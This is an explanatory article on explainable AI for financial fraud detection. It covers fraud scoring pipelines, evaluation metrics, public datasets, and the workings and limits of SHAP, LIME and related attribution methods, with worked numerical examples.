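# Explainable AI for financial fraud detection: the methods and their limits

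## How payment fraud is detected and who asks for an explanation

Payment fraud means taking money through a payment that the owner of the card or account did not make, or made only because they were deceived. Banks, card networks and merchants look for it by giving each payment a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The models that compute these scores often combine hundreds of inputs, and nobody can work out why a particular payment scored high just by reading the model. Explainable AI refers to methods that try to supply the reason. In fraud work, these methods usually produce a short list of facts that raised or lowered the score, such as a new device or a fourth purchase within the hour.

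### One payment, from checkout to decision

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control that a card issuer typically runs. When someone tries to pay, the issuer's server first checks within milliseconds that the card is active, that the balance and spending limit cover the amount, and that the PIN, if there is one, is correct. It then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand to refuse known bad kinds of payment, such as an internet purchase on an unsecured website. If the payment passes both layers, the issuer authorises it.

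The issuer then adds features, which are quantities computed from the card's history, to the payment's record. Examples are the card's average spending and the location of its previous purchase. Handwritten scoring rules and a trained model each turn these features into a score. For example, one rule gives a score of 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after the previous one and on a different continent. Investigators phone the cardholders in the most suspicious cases and label each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and these labels go back into the system. Anyone can read the scoring rules, but the trained model is useful because it finds combinations of features that no investigator has thought of, which is also why people want it explained.

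An online merchant can use the model earlier, so that the score determines whether the sale goes ahead. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a live system of this type at a large e-commerce merchant, using 231,362 transactions from eight weeks in autumn 2019. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and its scores run from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of payments) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). A human analyst decides on payments between the two thresholds, in the review band. The merchant's own rules also send analysts some payments from outside the band, which make up 6.2% of the dataset.

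Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the arrangement as a formula. For a payment with score $S$ and thresholds $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_H$,

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & S \le \lambda_L \\ \text{review} & \lambda_L < S < \lambda_H \\ \text{block} & S \ge \lambda_H \end{cases}$$

Below $\lambda_L$ the risk is approving a fraud, and above $\lambda_H$ it is blocking a legitimate customer. These errors have different costs. In the merchant's case, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase. They assumed that a wrongly declined sale carries a 50% chance of losing the purchase and a 10% chance of losing the customer's later business, worth three times the purchase, for an average cost of 80% of the purchase value.

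For a payment inside the band, the analyst sees the addresses, the items, the browser and device, the location of the internet connection and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. About 15% of the payments under review were fraudulent.

A wider band for manual review means fewer automatic mistakes but higher wage costs, and firms choose very different widths. According to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026), the gift card exchange Raise reviewed as many as 18% of its orders by hand before adopting custom models from the fraud platform Sardine, and now reviews 0.25%. Its rate of chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, fell from 0.53% to 0.29%. This is a vendor's success story, so the figures should be read with caution.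 But a firm that reviews so few orders by hand has hardly anyone to read explanations written for analysts.

It often takes days to find out whether a payment was fraudulent. In the working system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the issuer had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay the blind period. Some payments are never labelled, because a cardholder has nothing to dispute when a payment is blocked. Deng proves that past labels cannot guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Deng proposes auditing a random sample of these decisions, but this takes up the analysts' time that automation was meant to save. Because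 of the delay, when an analyst reads an explanation, nobody can check it against what really happened.

### Why most alerts are false

Because fraud is rare, a model's false alerts can outnumber its correct ones even when it flags few genuine payments. Suppose that 0.172% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the rate in a widely used public dataset, and that a model flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the genuine payments. It would raise 1,376 correct alerts and about 9,983 false ones, so only about 12% of its alerts would be fraud.

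| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,376 | 344 | 1,720 |
| Genuine | 9,983 | 988,297 | 998,280 |
| Total | 11,359 | 988,641 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are really fraud, here 1,376 out of 11,359, or about 12%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that set off an alert, here 1%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that calls every payment genuine would be right about 99.83% of payments and catch no fraud, while this model is right about 98.97%.

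An analyst reviewing these alerts would therefore be looking at a genuine payment seven times out of eight. An explanation that lists only reasons for suspicion would usually support the wrong conclusion.

The analysts also could not check all the alerts. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* says investigators can check closer to 0.1% of payments than 1%, which would be about 1,000 of the million. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed at 80%, there would be 2,374 alerts and precision would rise to 58%. But recall usually falls, because raising the alert threshold to improve precision lets more fraud through.

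The precision-recall curve plots this exchange over all possible thresholds, and the area under it (PR-AUC) condenses the curve into one number. The usual way to compute the area is average precision,

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold, going from the strictest to the loosest. The handbook has an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. One fraud gets the highest score and the other comes fourth, behind two genuine payments. Recall goes from 0 to 0.5 at a precision of 1, then from 0.5 to 1 at a precision of 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. Random scoring gets roughly the fraud rate, which is 0.2 in this example and 0.00172 in the million payments above.

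Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area is the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment, so guessing gets 0.5 however rare fraud is. ROC area and average precision can rank models differently. On the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulated data, a decision tree of unlimited depth had a higher ROC area than a tree of depth two (0.788 to 0.763) but a much lower average precision (0.309 to 0.496). Fraud is even harder to detect in real data. The handbook's *Real-world data* reports on a stream of about 400,000 payments a day, where only about ten of the hundred cards that a depth-two tree ranked most suspicious were compromised.

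### The models

Boosted trees are the standard choice for tabular data. Training builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their outputs. A model with several hundred trees is hard to read, even though each tree is easy to read on its own. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations. On the handbook's real card data, XGBoost reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.899, compared with 0.788 for logistic regression.

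Sequence networks process a card's payments in order, so they can detect patterns such as a run of small test purchases before a large one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the payments one at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer compares them all with each other at once. Both need a payment history. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) used sequences of 32 payments per card group for one such network and dropped every group with fewer, which leaves out new cards.

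A graph neural network scores an account or payment using information passed along its links to other accounts or payments. After two rounds, the score can depend on neighbours of neighbours. The people who build the model have to decide what counts as a link. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) treated each payment as a node and joined two payments if they shared a card identifier or a combination of address and product code. This gave 385,018 links among 590,540 payments.

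In Uddin and Aziz's comparison of the model families, the graph network did best on held-out payments, with a PR-AUC of 0.633 against 0.469 for XGBoost and 0.467 for the LSTM. In cross-validation, where the test portion rotates through the data, the LSTM came first with 0.659. Uddin and Aziz are unsure whether the graph network's lead comes from the links or just from pooling similar columns. Which model is most accurate therefore depends on the data and how they are split, and so does any claim that a model's accuracy justifies its opacity.

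Banks are also merging tasks that used to have separate models. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that a single JPMorgan model now detects fraud, predicts authorisations and retries failed payments, and that card fraud detection rose by as much as 85.5%. An explanation of a fraud score from such a model has to account for a system that also performs two other tasks.

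### The public data, and the difference between fraud and laundering

Banks rarely release payment data, so most research on explanations relies on a few public datasets. The best known comes from the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and the payments company Worldline. It contains 284,807 card payments made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. According to OpenML's description (2019), 28 of its columns, V1 to V28, are principal components, which are weighted combinations of original columns that the owners keep confidential. Only the time and amount columns have a readable meaning. A researcher can check whether an explanation accurately reflects a model trained on this data, but can't use the data to test whether the explanation would help an analyst, because an analyst can't interpret a reason such as "V14 was low". *FraudBench* (2026),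 a benchmark of attacks on fraud models, uses the dataset as a negative control because its columns carry no meaningful constraints.

The IEEE-CIS set is larger, and only some of its columns are readable. It contains 590,540 online payments from the fraud-prevention company Vesta, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and more than 400 columns. According to NVIDIA, some columns are plain (amount, card type, the buyer's email domain), some are counts whose exact meaning Vesta has masked, and a long series of V columns are features Vesta constructed itself. Grover, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications*, point out that anonymising such data often destroys patterns that reveal fraudsters, such as how they make up email addresses.

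The fraud rate is 3.5%, about twenty times that of the ULB data, so results from one dataset do not carry over to the other. At this rate, the model in the table above would have a precision of 74% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

IBM's synthetic data concern money laundering, the movement of illicit funds to conceal their origin, rather than payment fraud. A victim of payment fraud notices a strange charge and complains, and the complaint is used to label the charge as fraud. Nobody files such a complaint about laundering, and most of it goes undetected. A single laundering transfer may also look ordinary, because the evidence is in the pattern across accounts, and each bank sees only its own part of that pattern. For example, money may return to its starting point through a circle of shell companies.

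*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of missing labels by simulating an economy of people, companies and banks, some of them criminal. The simulator tracks illicit money from its source, so every transfer has a correct label. The largest sets have 175 to 180 million transactions, and in one of them 1 in 1,750 is laundering. On most of the sets, boosted trees with added graph features did about as well as graph networks or better. The simulator also records which pattern a laundering transfer belongs to, so researchers can compare an explanation with the scheme that produced the transfer. A match would show that the explanation identified the scheme, but it would not prove that the model had used it.

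### Who asks, and for what

The analyst has a queue of cases and perhaps a minute for each. *FAA Framework* (2025), which automates parts of card fraud investigation, lists alert fatigue among investigators' main difficulties, along with the duty to document evidence and a convincing chain of reasoning. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the merchant's analysts made two requests that go beyond a list of features with numbers. They wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and they suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that relevant details would be easier to find.

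A model developer wants to catch a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. PaySim, for example, is a simulated set of 6.3 million mobile-money payments. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) warns that its account-balance columns leak the answer, so a model can score very well by relying on them. An explanation that ranked those columns as most important would expose the problem before the model was used on real payments.

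Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee banks, care less about any single payment than about evidence that the bank understands its model, has documented and tested it, and would notice if it went wrong. Uddin and Aziz call a model that cannot explain a flagged payment "not deployable" from a compliance standpoint, but this is a legal claim that needs checking against the rules.

A customer whose payment is refused wants to know what went wrong and how to get the payment through. A full list of reasons might answer that, but it would be equally useful to a fraudster trying to avoid the next refusal. Altman and colleagues raise the same concern about publishing a bank's methods for detecting money laundering.

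The analyst and the customer want a local explanation, which concerns one payment. A global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over all payments, suits the developer and the supervisor better. The two can differ. For example, the purchase amount may be the most important feature overall but have had no effect on the payment the analyst is reviewing.

An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, has a structure that a person can read as its explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Practical constraints often determine which kind is used. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment with the merchant's analysts on its live system and were not allowed to alter the model, so they could test only post-hoc methods. Because a post-hoc method is separate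 from the model, it can give a wrong explanation of the model even when the model classifies the payment correctly.

Jesus and colleagues also object to grading explanations by how closely they track the model, since that reveals little about how much they help in real work. Analysts' approval is not enough either, because they may like an explanation that misdescribes the model. Every method should therefore be judged separately on faithfulness, usefulness and legal adequacy. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to produce the score. It is useful if the person who reads it makes better or faster decisions than they would with the score alone. It is legally adequate if it gives the supervisor or the customer what the law entitles them to.

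## Feature attributions: SHAP, LIME and their relatives

A feature attribution explains a fraud score by giving each feature of the payment a number for its share in the score. Most research on explaining fraud models uses SHAP or LIME. SHAP is a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing what the players in a game win together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as their winnings.

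### The Shapley value, worked for one payment

Suppose a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.80. The payment has a high amount, a new device and a country mismatch, meaning the card and the internet connection are from different countries. An ordinary payment with a usual amount, a known device and matching countries scores 0.02. To test the model without a feature, SHAP replaces that feature's value with the ordinary payment's value and scores the result. The high amount alone gives 0.05, the new device alone 0.10 and the country mismatch alone 0.04. The amount and device together give 0.40, the amount and mismatch 0.10, and the device and mismatch 0.20.

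How much a new device adds to the fraud score depends on the payment's other features. It raises the score of an ordinary payment from 0.02 to 0.10, but it raises the score of a payment that already has a high amount and a country mismatch from 0.10 to 0.80. The Shapley value accounts for this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds.

| Order | A adds | D adds | C adds |
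|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, C | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A, C, D | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| D, A, C | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D, C, A | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C, A, D | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| C, D, A | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.165 |

The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group of features already in place, and $v(S)$ is the score with only that group in place. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. For the new device the sum is $\tfrac13(0.08) + \tfrac16(0.35) + \tfrac16(0.16) + \tfrac13(0.70) = 0.345$.

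Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference, here 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of the two models' attributions.

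Most of the rise in this score comes from combinations of features, although the three values look like separate contributions. On their own, the features raise the score by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.02, a total of 0.13. The other 0.65, or 83% of the rise, appears only when features occur together. A and D together add 0.27 beyond their separate effects, D and C add 0.08, A and C add 0.03, and a further 0.27 appears only when all three are present. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the features involved, so the three values do not show how much of the rise came from single features and how much from combinations.

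A different model could add 0.27, 0.345 and 0.165 to a base of 0.02 and get the same explanation. But the two models respond differently if the analyst learns that the customer is on holiday, which accounts for the country mismatch. Removing the mismatch lowers the additive model's score from 0.80 to 0.635, but halves the original model's score to 0.40. SHAP can report a separate value for each pair of features, but 24 features make 276 pairs, too many for an analyst to read in a minute.

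### Computing the values

Three features make eight groups. Twenty-four make about 16.8 million, so SHAP software needs shortcuts, and which shortcut works depends on the model.

TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees. The output of a leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, depends only on the features tested along that path. As TreeSHAP moves down each path, it counts how many groups of features of each size would send the payment that way, without listing the groups. By additivity, the values for a boosted model are the sums of the values for its trees. The work grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every new feature. The exact values can differ depending on how TreeSHAP handles absent features. It can fill them in from background data, or it can follow both branches wherever the tree tests an absent feature, weighting each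 branch by how many training payments took it.

KernelSHAP needs only the ability to send inputs to a model and read the scores. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, set out how it turns the problem into a regression. It replaces the model with a sum, $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. It then picks the weights $w_i$ that best fit the model's scores, giving each group of features the importance

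$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $|z|$ the number present. For the empty and the full group this expression is infinite, so the fit has to match the scores 0.02 and 0.80 exactly. The six groups in between each get an importance of 1/3, and the best fit has the weights 0.27, 0.345 and 0.165. These are the Shapley values, yet the fit itself is poor. It overestimates all six groups, giving 0.635 for A and D together where the model gives 0.40. With many features, KernelSHAP fits only a random sample of groups, so its values also vary from run to run.

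For neural networks, DeepSHAP works backwards through the layers. At each layer it divides the difference between the payment and a reference payment among the inputs, using approximate rules. GradientSHAP builds on a method called integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a reference payment to the flagged one and averages the slope of the score along the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general formula, which for a flagged payment $x$ and a single reference payment $r$ comes to

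$$\phi_j = (x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(r + t\,(x - r)\bigr)\,dt.$$

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many reference payments from the background data. The method works better for amounts than for categories, because no real payment lies halfway between a known device and a new one.

### LIME and TreeInterpreter

LIME generates many altered copies of a payment, scores them with the fraud model, and fits a small linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It reports the linear model's coefficients, which don't have to add up to the payment's score. If each copy had only one feature changed, LIME would report drops of 0.60 for the amount, 0.70 for the device and 0.40 for the country. These numbers describe the fraud model accurately close to the payment, but they add up to 1.70, more than twice the score.

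A user of LIME has to decide what counts as close and how many features the linear model may use. These choices can change the explanation, and so can the random copies. Jesus and colleagues ran SHAP and TreeInterpreter with default settings on their merchant's fraud model, but had to tune LIME because of its randomness.

TreeInterpreter works only on trees. It starts from the average score at the top of a tree, follows the payment down, and credits each change in the average to the feature the tree has just tested. If a tree tests the device, then the amount, then the country, the averages could be 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80. The device would get 0.08, the amount 0.30 and the country 0.40, which reverses the Shapley ranking. The calculation is quick and its result adds up correctly, but it covers only one row of the table of orders above. When a payment scores high because of a combination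 of features, most of the credit goes to the feature tested last.

### The same score with a different explanation

Each row of the next table explains the same payment with the same score of 0.80.

| Calculation | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
| Model reads two copies of D | 0.338 | 0.121 for each copy | 0.201 |
| Reference payment also has a new device | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
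| Log-odds scale | 1.70 | 2.48 | 1.09 |

**Near-duplicate features.** SHAP can explain the same score differently when two features carry the same information. Suppose the data have one column for "device first seen today" and another for "device less than a day old", and the two always agree. One model reads only the first column, while another counts the device as new if either column is positive. Both models give every real payment the same score. SHAP gives the device column 0.345 in the first model, the largest value of any feature. In the second model, it gives each device column 0.121, the lowest value, and their total is only 0.242.

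Whether the models should get different explanations depends on what "absent" means. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define the two usual choices:

$$v^{\text{obs}}_S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v^{\text{int}}_S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\bigr].$$

The interventional version, $v^{\text{int}}$, draws the absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones. The observational version, $v^{\text{obs}}$, draws them only from payments that match the known features. With duplicate columns, the observational version gives 0.121 to each column in both models, including the column that one of the models never reads. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that a function $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$ never uses $X_2$,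 yet $X_2$ gets a non-zero value if the two are correlated. The interventional version is better for a developer who wants to know which columns the model reads, but it scores payments that cannot exist.

Velocity features count a card's payments over overlapping periods, such as the last hour, day and week, so they are correlated. Interventional SHAP may combine six purchases in the last hour with two in the last day, which is impossible. No such payment appears in the training data, so the model's score for it is arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that score in its average.

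Retraining can also change the ranking of correlated features. A boosted model tends to take the signal these features share from whichever one it picks first, and later trees fit what is left. With a new random seed, it may pick a different one first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously agree with each model's own attributions, stay the same for all equally good retrained models, and avoid ties. If one model ranks the hourly count above the daily count and another does the reverse, a fixed ranking without ties has to contradict one of the models.

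In their simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models was used. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause this. In real Lending Club data, the researchers found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair mattered clearly more. Hourly and daily counts are therefore a concern when they are about equally useful.

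Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This makes sense for describing what drives fraud scores in general, but the average is a doubtful explanation of a particular blocked payment, because only one of those models blocked it.

**Background data.** If the reference payment also comes from a new device, the new device gets an attribution of zero, and the amount and the country divide the remaining rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The original explanation compares the payment with ordinary payments, while this one compares it with other payments from new devices, so neither is wrong.

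In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of background data affects SHAP explanations. They trained eight kinds of model on 24 readable columns of the IEEE-CIS data and explained the predictions for one transaction, first with only genuine payments as background data and then with only fraudulent ones. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for naive Bayes, logistic regression and single decision trees. They changed more for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which most need explaining. Image recognition researchers often use a black image as the reference, but Psychoula and colleagues found no equally obvious reference for fraud. One transaction is weak evidence of how the models compare, but explanations depend on background data in any case because SHAP's formula uses it.

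Boosted classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the total to a probability only at the end. By default, the standard SHAP software explains the log-odds of such models. On this scale, a rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.10 is an increase of 1.69, almost as large as the 1.79 for a rise from 0.40 to 0.80. In the example, switching from probability to log-odds leaves the order of the three features unchanged but lowers the share of the rise that comes from interaction from 83% to 36%.

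The choice of scale can also change how features rank. Suppose the amount alone gave a score of 0.10 and the device alone left it at 0.02, and adding the country mismatch raised these scores to 0.50 and 0.60 respectively. The device would then rank slightly above the amount in probabilities but well below it in log-odds. An explanation given without its scale can therefore mislead even when every number in it is correct.

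### What the studies on fraud data measured

In the largest recent comparison, *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, de Lima and Pisani (2026) ran SHAP and LIME on five kinds of model and three datasets: the ULB card data, 19 columns of IEEE-CIS, and 480,000 synthetic card payments. For each model and dataset, they explained 25 frauds, one for each combination of five data splits and five random seeds. They then counted how many of each explanation's top ten features were also among the ten largest weights of a logistic regression trained on the same data. SHAP had the larger overlap in 11 of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, and de Lima and Pisani conclude that it did better overall.

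| Overlap, SHAP / LIME | ULB (30 features) | IEEE-CIS (19) | Synthetic (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% / 66% | 65% / 59% | 87% / 81% |
| Support vector machine | 71% / 67% | 66% / 58% | 87% / 82% |
| Decision tree | 56% / 55% | 39% / 45% | 84% / 82% |
| Random forest | 64% / 66% | 40% / 43% | 84% / 82% |
| Neural network | 52% / 54% | 49% / 40% | 84% / 82% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 53% | 83% |

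The last row, which is not in their paper, shows the overlap expected between random lists. Two lists of ten features drawn from twelve must share at least eight, so the high percentages for the synthetic data are almost no evidence that the explanations agree. On IEEE-CIS, the explanations of the decision tree, the random forest and the neural network overlapped with those of the logistic regression less than random lists would.

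This doesn't make those explanations wrong, because a random forest may use different features from a logistic regression, and a perfect explanation of the forest would then score low. SHAP also scores best in the table where the explained model is linear, like the yardstick. The study therefore shows how closely explanations resemble a logistic regression, not how faithful they are to the model they explain. Another complication is that De Lima and Pisani used training data with added artificial frauds as the background data, so SHAP compared each payment with a population that had a much higher share of fraud than real traffic.

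Their timings are more useful. SHAP took between 0.01 and 1.72 seconds per explanation and was slowest on random forests. LIME took about two to four seconds to set up for each model, then 0.02 to 0.41 seconds per explanation. Excluding setup, LIME was faster than SHAP in nine of the fifteen cases.

Psychoula and colleagues had reported much longer times in 2021. For boosted trees, one SHAP explanation took 120 seconds with 600 background payments and 242 seconds with 4,000, while LIME took about five seconds. They considered 600 payments the best compromise and said its running time was close to LIME's, which was true of their logistic regression (3.8 seconds against LIME's 4.4) but not of their boosted trees. They used methods that treat every model as a black box, so they did not benefit from the faster SHAP calculation available for trees.

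Studies outside fraud detection show the same disagreement over whether SHAP or LIME is faster. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports about 30 seconds for a SHAP explanation and 0.1 seconds for a LIME one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that LIME was far slower than TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree model. The claim that SHAP is slow therefore applies to KernelSHAP and similar sampling methods. A bank that scores payments with boosted trees has little reason to choose LIME for its speed.

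### Sequences of payments

Ordinary SHAP is poorly suited to a network that reads a card's history in order. If it alters only the latest payment and leaves the network's stored summary of the past unchanged, the latest payment is given all the attribution. TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, makes changes across the whole sequence. It applies KernelSHAP either to whole events, replacing them with an average event, or to whole features, replacing them with their averages throughout the history.

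Long histories make this calculation slow. The median sequence in the TimeSHAP data had about 139 events, which can form $2^{139}$ groups. TimeSHAP therefore works backwards from the latest event until the combined attribution of all older events is below a set tolerance, then treats those events as one. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median number of events to explain fell to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Even so, the standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs remained about as large as their average.

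Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for account takeover, in which a thief gains control of a customer's account. The data held about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In the sequences the model flagged, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events for 59%.

In one case with a score of 0.84, the transaction being examined contributed only 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed the change, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. With an explanation limited to the latest transaction, the analyst would have looked at the wrong event.

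The customer's age also had a high attribution, and a later audit found more false alerts for older customers. Attributions can help developers decide what to test, as this one did, even though it did not prove discrimination. The analysts recognized the takeover pattern, but this is weaker support for the method, because an explanation can be plausible even if the network did not use the pattern in that way.

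SHAP can attribute a prediction to links between accounts only if someone has first turned those links into columns, so links need another method. *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection* (Diaconu and Pele, 2026) used SHAP values for boosted trees on the IEEE-CIS data and removed nodes and links from a graph neural network's input to see what changed.

### The theoretical objections

Suppose a bank runs an extra check on purchases of $500 or more, so thieves favour amounts just below the limit. A model may then give a $490 purchase a high fraud score and a $510 purchase a lower one. Relative to an ordinary purchase of $40, the $490 amount gets a large positive attribution, even though raising it by $20 would lower the score.

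Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's score and the background average, and linear if a feature without interactions gets the value it would get on its own. In the worst case, a user who relies only on such an attribution can do no better than a coin toss at telling whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the score. More precisely, the user's lowest success rate among models where the score rises and the lowest among models where it falls add up to at most 1.

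The proof relies on the fact that a flexible model can behave in any way on data away from the payment. The attribution depends partly on such background data, so for any behaviour near the payment and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, none of them about fraud. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the example, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

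Defenders of SHAP can reply that the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. It also assumes features with more than a few possible values, which excludes yes-or-no flags such as "new device". As stated, it requires models that can form sloping lines, whereas boosted trees form steps, though the idea of the proof doesn't seem to depend on this. The best reply is that a Shapley value is meant to divide the difference between a payment's score and the average score for the background data among the features, not to predict the effect of a small change. A developer who wants to know how the score responds to the amount would do better to change the amount and score the payment again, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend.

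Shapley values can also rank a logically irrelevant feature above relevant ones. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the others are, and from which no feature can be dropped. In their example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, fixing features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees the outcome, and feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, larger in absolute value than the −0.120 each relevant feature gets. This happens because feature 1 does affect the outcome when some of the other features have different values, and the Shapley value averages over those cases too.

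They then checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Per input, their counts give rates of about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but neither result shows how often it occurs in trained fraud models.

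Marques-Silva and Huang's examples show that a Shapley value does not measure whether a feature is needed for a decision, and an analyst who reads it that way will check the wrong things. Their conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations seems too strong. Their later paper, *The Explanation Game* (2025), traces the fault to the choice of $v(S)$ and keeps the Shapley formula but uses a different $v(S)$.

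Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This can happen because interventional SHAP also evaluates the function on impossible combinations of feature values, and the results there can cancel out the feature's real effect. A bank could therefore be wrong to drop a column, or to declare it unused in an audit, because its average SHAP value is zero. To fix this, the researchers shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. They prove that a feature whose average is then close to zero has little effect on the model's output.

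Agreement between two attribution methods is only weak evidence that neither has these problems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so they may share the same fault.

### Causes, advice and counterfactuals

An attribution describes how a model arrived at a score. It is not evidence that the payment is fraudulent, because false alerts get explanations too. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* compared correct and false alerts on the ULB data, using a threshold that flagged at most 1% of genuine payments. The three features with the largest attributions made up about 54% of the total in correct alerts and about 55% in false ones, so an analyst could not have told the alerts apart by how concentrated the attribution was. This is only one measure of an explanation, and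 the features themselves may have differed.

A feature can have a large attribution without causing fraud. Thieves often use devices that the bank has not seen before, so a new device is a useful sign of fraud, although customers also buy new phones. If every customer kept the same phone for ten years, thieves would steal just as much, but a new device would be a clearer sign.

Attributions are also a poor guide to what to change. Suppose the bank uses the same thresholds as the merchant described earlier, approving payments that score below 0.50 and declining those above 0.617. The country mismatch has the smallest attribution in the example, but removing it lowers the score to 0.40, so the bank approves the payment. In the additive model with identical attributions, removing it leaves the score at 0.635, and the bank still declines the payment.

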